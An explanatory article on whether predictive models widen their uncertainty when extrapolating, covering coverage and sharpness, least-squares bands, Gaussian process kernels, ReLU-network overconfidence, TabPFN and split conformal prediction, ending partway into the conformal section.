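# Do models widen their uncertainty when they extrapolate beyond familiar magnitudes and regimes?

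## What it means for a model to widen its uncertainty

A predictive model is a rule, usually fitted to past measurements, that takes inputs and estimates a quantity nobody has measured yet, such as tomorrow's temperature or how tightly a drug binds to a protein. Many models also return a measure of how far off the estimate could be, like the ranges in weather forecasts or the error bars on physics simulations. This measure matters most in extrapolation, which is prediction for inputs or outcomes outside the range or conditions of the training data (the measurements behind the fit). An engineer who has tested beams with loads of up to 10 tonnes and needs to know what happens at 30 has no nearby measurement to compare the prediction with. The engineer can still plan a safety margin if the model's error band widens by the right amount between 10 and 30 tonnes, but has no warning if the band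 stays narrow.

### Intervals, coverage and sharpness

The usual measure of uncertainty is a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, called the nominal level. Suppose a weather service gives a 90% interval for each day's high, such as 18 to 22 °C. Over many days, about nine in ten of these intervals should contain the measured high. Coverage is the share that actually do. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, likens coverage to accuracy because each interval either contains the true value or doesn't, and coverage is the average of those results. A model whose 90% intervals contain only 70% of the true values is overconfident.

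Calibration is broader than coverage because it requires stated probabilities to match observed frequencies at every level. It also applies to yes-or-no predictions, where about 70% of predictions made with 70% confidence should turn out right. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, point out that a model can have correct coverage at one nominal level and be miscalibrated at others, so correct coverage for 90% intervals doesn't show that a model is calibrated overall.

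A model can also avoid misses by always predicting the average of its training data with an enormous interval. The true value will almost never fall outside that interval, but the prediction is useless. Evaluators therefore also look at sharpness, which is how narrow the intervals are, regardless of their coverage. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposed that forecasters should make their forecasts as sharp as they can while staying calibrated.

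"Probabilistic Forecasts, Calibration and Sharpness" compares four imaginary forecasters, and two of them show why sharpness matters. Each day, a number μ is drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 1, and the day's outcome is then drawn from a bell curve centred on μ with variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and centres the forecast on it. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and issues the same forecast every day, a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 2. Both are calibrated in that their 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes over the long run, but the ideal forecaster's intervals are 3.3 units wide and the climatological forecaster's are 4.7.

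In the same set-up, the climatological interval runs from −2.33 to 2.33. It contains the outcome 98% of the time on days when μ is 0, but only 25% of the time on days when μ is 3, a value that μ reaches or passes about once in 740 draws. Its coverage still averages 90% because higher coverage on ordinary days offsets the misses on unusual ones. Haußmann and colleagues distinguish between marginal coverage, which is averaged over all inputs, and conditional coverage, which is measured at one particular input. They note that conditional coverage usually can't be achieved without further assumptions. A single coverage figure for a whole test set therefore gives little information about extrapolation if most of the test cases resemble the training data.

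Evaluators who want coverage and sharpness in a single number often use the interval score. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, write it, for an interval from l to u, as

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the true value falls outside the interval)

where α is the probability left outside the interval, 0.1 for a 90% interval. Lower is better. Take the 18 to 22 °C interval again and a rival that gives 14 to 26 °C, both at 90%. If the day reaches 21 °C, both intervals contain it, and the scores are just their widths, 4 and 12. If the day reaches 25 °C, the narrow interval misses by 3 degrees and scores 4 + 20 × 3 = 64, while the wide one still scores 12. The break-even point is 22.4 °C, so a miss of less than half a degree already cancels the advantage of being 8 degrees narrower. The penalty is steeper at higher nominal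 levels: the factor is 40 for a 95% interval and 100 for a 98% one. The score is also "proper", which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe.

Scores can be a little hard to interpret far from the data, though. The interval score has the same units as the quantity being forecast, so a few large misses can dominate an average. Bracher and colleagues warn of this for forecasts many weeks ahead and suggest looking at each horizon separately. Different scores can also rank bad forecasts differently. In one of their examples, two forecasts of a count have means of 60 and 80 and standard deviations of about 31 and 27, and the count turns out to be 190. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome, rates the wider forecast centred on 60 as better. A weighted average of interval scores rates the one centred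 on 80 as better, because its quantiles lie closer to 190. The second ranking seems more useful for a hospital counting beds.

### Growth, coverage and ranking

An interval can widen away from the data and still be much too narrow, so it helps to keep three tests apart.

The growth test compares interval widths outside the training data with widths inside. It is the easiest of the three tests to run because it needs only the model's output, not true values. Valdenegro-Toro lists such growth among the basic expectations for any estimate of a model's ignorance. Some methods cannot meet it. The simplest form of conformal prediction, for example, uses a model's errors on held-out data to set a single interval width for all inputs. The result also depends on whether width is measured in absolute terms or as a share of the value. A change from ±10 around a value of 100 to ±50 around a value of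 1,000 is growth in absolute terms, but relative to the value, the band shrinks from ±10% to ±5%.

The coverage test checks whether the uncertainty grew enough. It requires true values from outside the training range, scored separately from the familiar cases. Haußmann and colleagues ran the comparison on an artificial curve with four quite different ways of estimating uncertainty. All four came close to their nominal coverage on test points inside the training interval, but departed clearly from it once the test set included points outside that interval. Something similar happens with classifiers, which give a confidence for each answer instead of an interval. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces 2019 results from Ovadia and colleagues, who corrupted test inputs at five levels of increasing severity. Across several methods and datasets, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew with severity, and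 it grew least for ensembles (sets of models whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty).

True values from far outside the training range tend to be scarce, and small samples make coverage hard to interpret. A perfectly calibrated model's 90% intervals will contain 16 or fewer of 20 true values about 13% of the time. Coverage of 80% on 20 cases is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence, while 40% would be strong evidence.

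The ranking test checks whether wider intervals go with larger errors, regardless of the intervals' absolute size. Valdenegro-Toro describes two ways to do this. One is to plot each prediction's error against its stated uncertainty and compute a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which is 1 when the two orderings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. The other is to remove the most uncertain predictions step by step and see whether the average error of the rest falls, since it would stay flat if uncertainties were assigned at random. A model that passes this test is useful even if all its intervals are too narrow by the same factor, because a laboratory can still decide which predictions to check first. But a good correlation over a mixture of near and far cases may show only that the model separates near from far, so its ranking of the far cases among themselves needs to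 be tested separately.

### Leaving the training data along an axis, into a new regime, or in time

An input can fall outside the training data in several ways, and a model may handle one but fail in another. In the simplest case, a measurable quantity such as load, temperature, pressure or size goes beyond its training range. The distance is then easy to define and can be expressed in multiples of that range.

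Entering a new physical regime is different because the process that produces the values changes. Suppose someone fits a model to the density of water at sea-level pressure between 20 and 80 °C. At 95 °C, 15 degrees past its data, the model will probably still be accurate. At 105 °C, only 10 degrees further, the water has become steam and its density has fallen more than a thousandfold. Distance along the temperature axis doesn't capture this change. Researchers often call data from a different population or regime than the training data out-of-distribution, and in practice they need a substitute for distance, such as similarity to the nearest training example or a label for the regime.

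Over time, the relationship between inputs and outcomes can change even when the inputs still look familiar. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a patient with a cough and cold-like symptoms, which suggested something different during the COVID-19 pandemic than in an ordinary year. Those symptoms would have been well inside the training range of a diagnostic model built before 2020, so a method that widens intervals only for unusual inputs would have left the intervals narrow. Time also differs from load or temperature in that nobody can collect future measurements in advance.

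These situations overlap. A forecast of record heat involves a higher temperature and a later date than any in the training data, and possibly an atmospheric state that the data do not include.

### Noise and ignorance

Whether an interval should grow depends on the kind of uncertainty it contains. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation that more training data of the same kind would not remove, such as the scatter in repeated readings from the same instrument. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data could reduce it. The boundary between the two can shift, since a richer model may explain what a simpler one treats as noise. One would expect mainly the epistemic part to grow with distance from the data.

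A standard identity splits the variance of a prediction into the two parts. Suppose that several models are all plausible given the training data, and that for an input x each one supplies a mean μ(x) and a noise variance σ²(x). Then

Var(y|x) = E[σ²(x)] + Var[μ(x)]

with the average E and the variance Var on the right taken over the plausible models. The average noise is the aleatoric term, and the disagreement between the means is the epistemic term.

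For example, an ensemble might contain five models with noise variances of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. At an input in the middle of the training data, they predict means of 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2. The variance of these means is 0.02, so the total variance is 1.02 and the standard deviation is about 1.01, nearly all of it from noise. Far outside the data, the same models predict means of 14, 17, 20, 23 and 26. If the noise variances stay the same, the total variance becomes 1.0 + 18 = 19 and the standard deviation rises to 4.4, so the ensemble passes the growth test.

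Suppose, however, that the true value is 40. The ensemble's average of 20 is then more than four standard deviations away. All five models err in the same direction, and the split measures only their disagreement, so the error they share adds nothing to the stated uncertainty. Haußmann and colleagues list several sources of epistemic uncertainty that help explain this. Two are randomness in the training procedure and the particular sample of data, and an ensemble can capture both if its members vary in both. But a family of models may also be unable to represent the truth, or the truth may change between training and use, and then the members can agree closely on a wrong answer. The paper notes that whether estimated uncertainty grows after such a change depends on the method, because most methods assume that training and test data come from the same distribution.

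A model learns the aleatoric term, the size of the noise, from the training data, and Valdenegro-Toro observes that there is no reason to expect that estimate to hold elsewhere. Using the same value of 1.0 for the far input in the example was an assumption.

### A straight line taken past its data

The oldest case is simple enough to work through by hand. Someone measures y at x = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, fits a straight line by least squares, and wants an interval for a new measurement at some x₀. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a statistics course page, gives the standard formula, in which the standard error of the prediction is

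s · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here s is the typical scatter of the points around the line, n is the number of points, x̄ is the average of the x values, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that average. For these eleven points, n is 11, x̄ is 5 and Sxx is 110. The 1 under the root accounts for noise in the new measurement, 1/n for uncertainty in the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty in its slope. A small error in the slope shifts the prediction more the farther x is from the middle of the data, so the last term grows with the square of that distance.

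If s is 1, the standard error is 1.04 at x₀ = 5, 2.6 at 30 and 9.1 at 100. Noise accounts for more than nine-tenths of the variance at 5, while uncertainty in the slope accounts for nearly 99% of it at 100. A 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors on either side of the prediction, the multiplier for eleven points and two fitted coefficients. If the true relationship is a straight line and the noise is normally distributed with constant variance, these intervals have exactly 95% coverage at any distance.

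Now let the truth be slightly bent, y = x + 0.02x² plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaged over the noise, the least-squares line through the eleven points is y = 1.2x − 0.3. Within the data it never strays more than 0.3 from the true curve. The bend raises the scatter around the line by about 2%, which nobody would notice in eleven points. Further out the picture is different:

| x₀ | Half-width of the 95% band (s = 1) | Distance from the line to the true curve |
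|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 30 | 5.9 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 20.6 | 180.3 |

At x₀ = 20 the intervals contain somewhat under half of new measurements, and by 30 they contain almost none. At 100 the line predicts about 120, give or take 21, but the true value is 300. The band still grows steadily and is always widest where the error is largest, so the line passes the growth test and scores perfectly on ranking. It fails badly only on coverage, because the band grows in proportion to distance while the error grows with the square of distance.

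The formula widens the band to account for uncertain coefficients, but it has no term for the possibility that the relationship isn't linear. The course notes *Prediction and Robustness* cautiously conclude that data from one range are no evidence of a linear relationship outside it, and advise avoiding extrapolation where possible. More data from the same range can make the interval worse by narrowing it around the same wrong prediction. With a hundred measurements at each of the eleven x values, the band at x₀ = 100 shrinks to less than ±3. An analyst with that many points could detect the bend, but would have to check for it.

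If the analyst includes an x² term when fitting the original eleven points, the uncertainty in its coefficient widens the 95% band at x₀ = 100 to about ±710. This band has the right coverage, but with a true value of 300 it would usually include both positive and negative values. The eleven points give little help in deciding whether to include the x² term, because the standard error of its coefficient is 0.034, larger than the coefficient's true value of 0.02. The width at 100 therefore depends mostly on which family of curves the analyst considered before fitting.

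## Continuing a curve past its data with Gaussian processes and neural networks

Methods more flexible than a straight line don't commit the analyst to one formula, but they still need a rule for continuing a curve where there are no measurements. In an artificial-curve experiment, Haußmann and colleagues compared a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network, a repulsive ensemble and a neural network with conformal intervals. They trained each method on points from a finite interval, then plotted its prediction and 95% band past both ends.

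The four bands look similar inside the interval but visibly differ in the shaded regions, which the paper attributes to each method's assumptions. It also reports each prediction's error divided by its stated standard deviation. These ratios should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and inside the interval they roughly do. When the test set also includes the shaded regions, the distribution of the ratios becomes broader and distorted for all methods. Since that test set still includes the points inside the interval, the ratios for the shaded regions alone must be even further from the expected distribution.

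### How a kernel sets the band

A Gaussian process treats the unknown curve as a random draw from a large family of curves. The analyst describes the family with an average curve, often zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the curve's values at two inputs. If the covariance is high, a measurement at x greatly narrows the plausible values at x′. After measurements, the prediction is the average of the curves that remain plausible, and the uncertainty band is their spread plus the measurement noise.

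The most common kernel is the squared exponential:

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the curve before any data, and ℓ is the length-scale, roughly the distance over which the curve changes substantially. One noise-free measurement is enough to show what this kernel does far from data. When two quantities are jointly normal, learning one of them reduces the variance of the other by their covariance squared, divided by the variance of the first. At a distance d from the measurement, the remaining variance is therefore

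σ² − [σ² exp(−d²/2ℓ²)]² / σ² = σ²(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

The variance is zero at the measurement, 63% of σ² at one length-scale and 98% at two, and it barely grows after that. If the average curve is zero and the measured value is y₁, the prediction at distance d is y₁ exp(−d²/2ℓ²), which is 61% of y₁ at one length-scale, 14% at two and about 1% at three. Far enough from the measurement, the prediction and its uncertainty band return to the average curve and band that the analyst started with, whatever the measured value was.

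A linear kernel describes a different family, straight lines of unknown height and slope. With distances measured from the data point x₁, it can be written as

k(x, x′) = σ² + s²(x − x₁)(x′ − x₁)

The same rule now leaves a variance of s²d², which has no ceiling. Setting s = σ/ℓ makes the two kernels agree close to the measurement:

| Distance from the measurement | Standard deviation, squared exponential | Standard deviation, linear |
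|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ℓ | 0.47 σ | 0.5 σ |
| 1 ℓ | 0.80 σ | 1 σ |
| 2 ℓ | 0.99 σ | 2 σ |
| 3 ℓ | 1.00 σ | 3 σ |
| 10 ℓ | 1.00 σ | 10 σ |

Both kernels have a variance of σ² at x₁ before the measurement, so they assign the measured value the same probability. The measurement therefore gives no reason to prefer either kernel, although their bands differ tenfold in width at ten length-scales.

A ceiling on the band's width is sensible for a quantity that fluctuates around a stable level, such as the water level in a harbour. For a quantity with a trend, a model with such a ceiling can do worse than the straight line. One example is the slightly bent curve from the previous section, y = x + 0.02x², measured from 0 to 10 with noise of standard deviation 1. A Gaussian process with an average of zero, σ = 10 and ℓ = 5 predicts roughly 0 ± 20 both at x = 30, where the true value is 48, and at x = 100,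 where it is 300. The band is equally wide at both points, even though the second error is about six times the first.

In practice, analysts usually estimate σ, ℓ and the noise level by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed measurements most probable. This helps inside the data range. Outside it, the band's width still has a ceiling, because the ceiling comes from the form of the kernel. The fitted values only determine how high the ceiling is and how soon the band reaches it.

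### Bands from many networks

An ordinary neural network has one fixed value for each of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, so it returns one curve. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights instead. The distribution starts as a prior, and Bayes' rule updates it with the data. For most networks the updated distribution can't be computed exactly, so Haußmann and colleagues used variational inference, which approximates it with a simpler distribution. In their regression example, this was an independent bell curve for each weight. Training adjusts the centres and widths of the bell curves to fit the data while staying close to the prior. To make a prediction, the analyst draws many sets of weights and runs the network with each. The resulting curves form a band, as with the five-model ensemble in the previous section.

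A repulsive ensemble is a small set of networks trained together with a penalty that increases when their outputs are similar. Ordinary ensembles rely on different random starting weights for variety, but their members can still end up with nearly the same curve, which makes the band too narrow. The repulsive penalty compares outputs on batches of training data, so it affects disagreement in the shaded regions only indirectly.

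Neither method has an equivalent of σ² that an analyst can read as an upper limit on the uncertainty. The band's shape outside the data depends on how each network continues its curve. For one very common type of network, an analyst can work out how the curve continues.

### Why a ReLU classifier ends up certain

Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU is linear on each side of its single kink, so a network made of ReLUs and weighted sums is affine (a linear function plus a constant) except at the kinks where its affine pieces meet. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) worked out the consequences for classifiers in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

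Their argument starts from the fact that a network with finitely many units has finitely many affine pieces, each occupying a convex region of the input space. A straight ray from the origin can enter a convex region only once, so it changes regions finitely many times and then stays in the last one. From there on, every output is an affine function of distance along the ray.

A classifier turns its outputs, one score per class, into probabilities by exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum. If the scores are affine in distance and have different slopes, the probability of the class with the largest slope tends to 1 as distance grows. For example, if the gap between two classes' scores starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the classifier's confidence is 73% at distance 2, 99.3% at distance 10 and 99.995% at distance 20. The confidence grows only because the input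 is farther away, even if nothing in the training data supports it.

The theorem holds for almost every direction unless two classes have identical slopes in the last region, which would be very unusual in a trained network. Dividing all scores by a constant called the temperature, a common fix for overconfident classifiers, doesn't help here. With a temperature of 2, the classifier in the example reaches the same confidences at twice the distance. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to image classifiers, because pixel values have fixed limits and an image can't move infinitely far along a ray. They trained these classifiers with added noise images and a penalty for confident answers on them, which lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated kinds of images.

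They also proved the opposite result for radial basis function networks, which build their scores from bumps centred on the training points, with the same shape as the squared exponential kernel. Far from all the training points, every score is close to zero, so each class gets nearly the same probability, as one would want from a classifier without relevant data.

### What a distribution over weights adds

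Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the single set of weights with a Gaussian distribution over them and studied classifiers with two classes. The score then has a mean and a variance, and a standard approximation gives the confidence as the logistic function of

z = mean / √(1 + (π/8) × variance)

Far along a ray, the mean score grows in proportion to the distance d, as m·d. Because the slope is uncertain, the score's standard deviation also grows in proportion to d, as s·d, and its variance grows as s²d². The numerator and denominator of z therefore grow at the same rate, so z approaches m/(0.63 s) instead of going to infinity, which caps the confidence below 1.

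The result also holds if only the weights in the network's last layer have a distribution, which takes much less computation. A Laplace approximation can provide this distribution by centring a Gaussian on the trained weights and setting its width from the curvature of the training loss. It works on already trained networks and leaves the boundary between the classes unchanged, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't drop.

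However, a cap below 1 can still be very high. If m and s are both 0.5, the confidence levels off at 83%, but if s is 0.1, it levels off at 99.97%. The value of s depends on the training data and on the prior for the weights. Kristiadi and colleagues show that a wider prior lowers confidence far from the training data, but also near it, where high confidence may be justified. As the prior variance goes to zero, the model reverts to the original overconfident network.

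Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, attribute the overconfidence to how fast the variance grows relative to the mean. In a network with a finite number of ReLUs, the variance grows with the square of distance, so the standard deviation grows only as fast as the mean. Their extension adds a Gaussian process built from infinitely many ReLUs, with kinks spread over the whole input range. More of these ReLUs become active as the input moves outwards, so the variance grows with the cube of distance, while the mean is unchanged. In the formula above, z then shrinks like 1/√d, and the confidence tends to 50% for two classes, or 1/C for C classes.

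Confidence can approach this limit slowly. With m = 0.5 and s = 0.1 again, and an added variance of 0.001 d³, confidence is 98% at distance 10, 69% at distance 1,000 and 52% at distance 100,000. A larger coefficient makes confidence fall faster but also adds uncertainty closer to the data. The paper's tests scaled up test images by increasing factors. The extended networks reached uniform confidence at fairly small factors, but on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the original Bayesian network stayed far above it.

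The benefit varied more for images that differed from the training data but were not extremely distant from it. The paper used confidence to detect images from unrelated datasets and measured the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. The extension cut this rate from 24.8% to 3.9% for networks trained on MNIST, but only from 69.5% to 65.8% for those trained on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. For these tests the extension also measured distance inside the network's hidden layers, because distance in raw pixels is a poor guide to how unfamiliar a photograph is.

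Methods that score equally well on familiar inputs can also behave differently far from them. Haußmann and colleagues trained classifiers on two interlocking crescents of points after removing the data from a central square. On ordinary test points, the variational network had the same calibration error, 0.032, as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that approaches the exact distribution over weights. But the variational network represented its uncertainty in the empty square as noise, which more data wouldn't reduce, rather than as a lack of data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo separated the uncertainty caused by the crescents' overlap from the uncertainty caused by missing data.

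### When the output is a quantity

These theorems concern class probabilities and apply only partly to regression. A regression network's prediction continues along a straight line, with no step that turns a growing score into certainty. Whether the network becomes overconfident therefore depends on how the uncertainty band around that line grows.

A neural network with a single set of weights has no epistemic band. Its only uncertainty is the noise level, if it estimates one, and that estimate may not hold outside the data. An ensemble of ReLU networks has an epistemic band, as does a Bayesian ReLU network with a Gaussian distribution over its weights. Far enough from the data, each ensemble member or weight sample follows its own straight line, so the standard deviation grows in proportion to distance.

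Such a network therefore passes the growth test in absolute terms, but its band eventually stops growing relative to the prediction. If the slope has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, then, ignoring constants and noise, the 95% band is about ±39% of the prediction at distances of both 100 and 10,000. This band is much like the one around the least-squares line, and it fails in the same way if the true relationship bends.

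The infinite-feature extension makes the standard deviation grow faster, as distance to the power 1.5. Between distances of 10 and 1,000, the standard deviation grows by a factor of 100 in an ordinary Bayesian ReLU network and 1,000 in the extended one, but an error due to a quadratic bend grows by a factor of 10,000. The extension therefore delays the point at which the error outgrows the uncertainty band but doesn't prevent it. Its guarantee is meaningful in classification because complete ignorance can be expressed as equal probability for every class. In regression, the equivalent would be an infinitely wide band, which is useless.

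Past the data, bump-shaped functions return a classifier to equal probabilities, which is appropriately cautious. In regression, the same functions return the curve to its starting average, with a band of fixed width around it, so the predictions are confidently wrong if the quantity has a trend.

### A prior learned from synthetic tables

TabPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that predicts one column of a table from the others. Its developers write a program that generates artificial datasets and train the network to make predictions on them. Its uncertainty comes from this training rather than from a kernel or a prior for weights that the developers write down.

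Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe in *TabPFN* how the developers trained the second version of the model. The developers generated about 130 million synthetic datasets, each from a random diagram of causes and effects in which small neural networks or decision trees computed each variable from its causes and some noise. They split every dataset into training and test rows, then gave the transformer the training rows and the inputs of the test rows. The transformer returned a probability distribution for each missing test value, and the loss was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct value. According to *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the distribution consists of probabilities for a series of bins that cover the possible values.

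To do well on this task across millions of datasets, the network has to give wide distributions where the training rows leave the answer uncertain and narrow ones elsewhere. With enough training, its output approaches the Bayesian prediction with the generating program as the prior. A user can then input a real table and get distributions without further training.

TabPFN's uncertainty past the data is whatever was appropriate in similar situations in its synthetic training datasets. In the second version, training and test rows came from the same distribution, so the network would have been trained mostly on test rows within the range of the training rows or slightly beyond it, and much less on rows at several times that range. Users also can't inspect the prior as they can a kernel, because the synthetic datasets are proprietary. Zhang and colleagues found that TabPFN did substantially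 worse than ordinary least squares when 100 input columns all had the same effect on the outcome, and more data didn't help. They suspect that such relationships were rare among the synthetic datasets.

### TabPFN and Gaussian processes inside the data range

*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compares TabPFN v2.5 with Gaussian processes, both at default settings, on six test functions and two real datasets. The test points came from the same input ranges as the training points, so the comparison tests interpolation. The paper reports interval scores for 95% intervals, divided by the standard deviation of the target, and splits each score into the interval's width and a penalty for misses.

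Neither method won consistently. The most instructive problem for overconfidence is buckling, which has four inputs, some of them categories rather than numbers. These are the median results over 20 training sets at the lower of two noise levels:

| Training points | Method | Typical error | Average width | Penalty for misses | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Gaussian process | 0.174 | 0.044 | 1.523 | 1.567 |
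| 40 | TabPFN v2.5 | 0.419 | 0.655 | 0.001 | 0.656 |
| 160 | Gaussian process | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.056 |
| 160 | TabPFN v2.5 | 0.097 | 0.153 | 0.002 | 0.155 |

With 40 points, the Gaussian process made more accurate predictions than TabPFN, but its band was far too narrow. Its root-mean-square error was about eight times the band's half-width. TabPFN's errors were more than twice as large, but its band was wide enough to contain nearly all of them, which gave it the better score. With 160 points, the Gaussian process did better on both measures.

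The band is probably narrow partly because the Gaussian process used a single best-fitting set of kernel parameters, as if these were known exactly. Several quite different settings may be plausible given forty points, and the band does not include that uncertainty. Johnson and colleagues mention that the likelihood was hard to optimise for this problem at low noise.

The kernel mattered on other problems too. On Griewank, a smooth, rippled test function, with ten inputs and 400 points, the Gaussian process scored 0.033 and TabPFN 0.469 (lower is better). On Rosenbrock, a function with a curved valley, the Gaussian process scored 1.588 and TabPFN 0.500, but changing the kernel improved the Gaussian process considerably. If the choice of prior makes this much difference within the range of the data, it can only matter more outside it.

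TabPFN's wide intervals are not always an advantage. *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) fitted both methods to 20 noise-free points from each of five curves. TabPFN's intervals were substantially wider, and it tended to treat real wiggles as noise. This helped near a sudden jump, but on rapidly varying curves the intervals covered much of the response's range.

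### TabPFN past the data range

Zhang and colleagues also ran a direct test of extrapolation with the second version. They placed 11 or 31 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, computed a known function there, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both methods then gave 95% intervals on a grid from −4.5 to 4.5, which reaches three and a half units past each end of a range only two units wide. The results are averages over 100 datasets, here with 31 training points:

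| True function | Method | Coverage inside | Coverage outside | Width inside | Width outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | TabPFN | 94% | 98% | 0.39 | 5.9 |
| Linear | Gaussian process | 82% | 72% | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| Quadratic | TabPFN | 94% | 68% | 0.42 | 11.9 |
| Quadratic | Gaussian process | 86% | 8% | 0.39 | 1.9 |
| Step | TabPFN | 94% | over 99% | 0.55 | 3.8 |
| Step | Gaussian process | 88% | over 99% | 0.52 | 2.4 |
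| Piecewise linear | TabPFN | 94% | over 99% | 0.48 | 5.0 |
| Piecewise linear | Gaussian process | 90% | 53% | 0.43 | 0.9 |

Both methods' uncertainty bands widened outside the data on all four functions. TabPFN's widened about 15-fold for the linear function and 28-fold for the quadratic one, compared with 6-fold and 5-fold for the Gaussian process. Even so, TabPFN's bands missed about a third of the values on the quadratic function. With 11 training points, they covered only 43% of the values, and the Gaussian process's bands covered 4%.

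The quadratic function is hard because it reaches about 20 at the end of the grid, whereas the training values lay between roughly 0 and 1. Past the data, TabPFN's prediction stayed near the last observed level and the Gaussian process's prediction returned to zero. Staying level is correct for a step function, so TabPFN's near-complete coverage on that function is little evidence of how it would handle a trend.

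The results also depend partly on the choice of priors. The kernels that the paper lists for the Gaussian process all had variance that levels off, and its prior mean was zero. With a linear kernel, it would presumably have done much better on the linear function. Its intervals were also too narrow inside the range of the data, so extrapolation doesn't explain all of its undercoverage. The coverage figures are averages over points from just past the data to the end of the grid, so coverage at the far end of the quadratic curve is probably worse than they suggest for both methods.

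Most evidence on later versions concerns predictions rather than intervals. *TabularMath* (2026) tested version 2.5 on tables generated from school mathematics problems, with some answers beyond the training range. The model's median R², the share of variation that the predictions account for, fell from 0.999 on a random split to 0.76 out of range. It was the only one of nine tabular methods with a positive median out of range, so its predictions follow trends to some extent, but it got only 7.8% of the out-of-range answers exactly right. Its intervals would need to widen to reflect this loss of precision, and R² doesn't measure interval width.

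Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report on the model released that September, ranks the model first on ScoringBench, which scores whole predicted distributions. The report also includes results for predicting new groups, such as an unseen hospital, and later dates. Tuned ensembles of conventional neural networks did best on the full set of these harder tasks, although TabPFN-3.5 matched the strongest competitors on tables of up to 100,000 rows. These rankings don't show how often prediction intervals contain the true value at a stated distance from the training data.

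The results for version 2 may not apply to TabPFN-3.5, because its developers changed both the synthetic datasets and the way numbers enter the network. One new input is each value's rank among the training values in its column. A value just above the training maximum gets the same rank as one a hundred times larger. The network also receives the standardised value, which differs between the two, but it's hard to predict from the design how the uncertainty band will respond.

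### Assumptions that the data cannot check

The infinite-feature extension is the clearest example of why training data can't determine how wide the band should be. Its added variance is close to zero near the data and large far away, so multiplying it by ten hardly changes the likelihood of the training data but makes the band much wider far from them. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore had to set the size of this variance by other means. When they tuned it on held-out data of the familiar kind, the network tended to stay overconfident elsewhere, so they also tried tuning it on noise images. This improved the detection of unfamiliar images but slightly worsened calibration on familiar ones.

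The same freedom exists in the other methods, though it is less visible. Many kernels give similar curves among the measurements but different ones beyond them, as do many distributions over weights and many programs for generating synthetic tables. The uncertainty band past the data comes from these choices. Haußmann and colleagues similarly conclude that uncertainties outside the training range reflect assumptions and architecture more than the observations.

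An analyst can still test the modeling choices over a limited distance by holding back the outermost measurements, fitting the model to the rest and checking how often its uncertainty intervals contain the held-back values. With data from 0 to 10, one could fit from 0 to 7 and test from 7 to 10. A kernel that fails this test is a poor candidate for predictions at 13. Passing is some reason to trust the kernel at 13 but very little reason to trust it at 100, because a bend too slight to matter over three units can cause large errors over ninety.

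## Conformal intervals for a material stretched past its calibration data

Holding back the outermost measurements tests whether a model's intervals are wide enough. Conformal prediction uses the errors on held-back data to set the width of the intervals. It works with any predictive model, even one that fits badly, and doesn't assume a particular noise distribution.

### Setting the width from held-out errors

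Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the simplest version, split conformal prediction:

1. Fit the model on one part of the data and keep n other cases for calibration.
2. Give each calibration case a score, such as the absolute difference between the predicted and the measured value.
3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest, where α is the allowed share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
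4. For a new input, report the prediction plus or minus q.

With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, q is the 90th-smallest error, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that error is 2.5 units, every interval is the prediction ± 2.5 units.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. Under exchangeability, the new case's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. If it is, the interval contains the true value.

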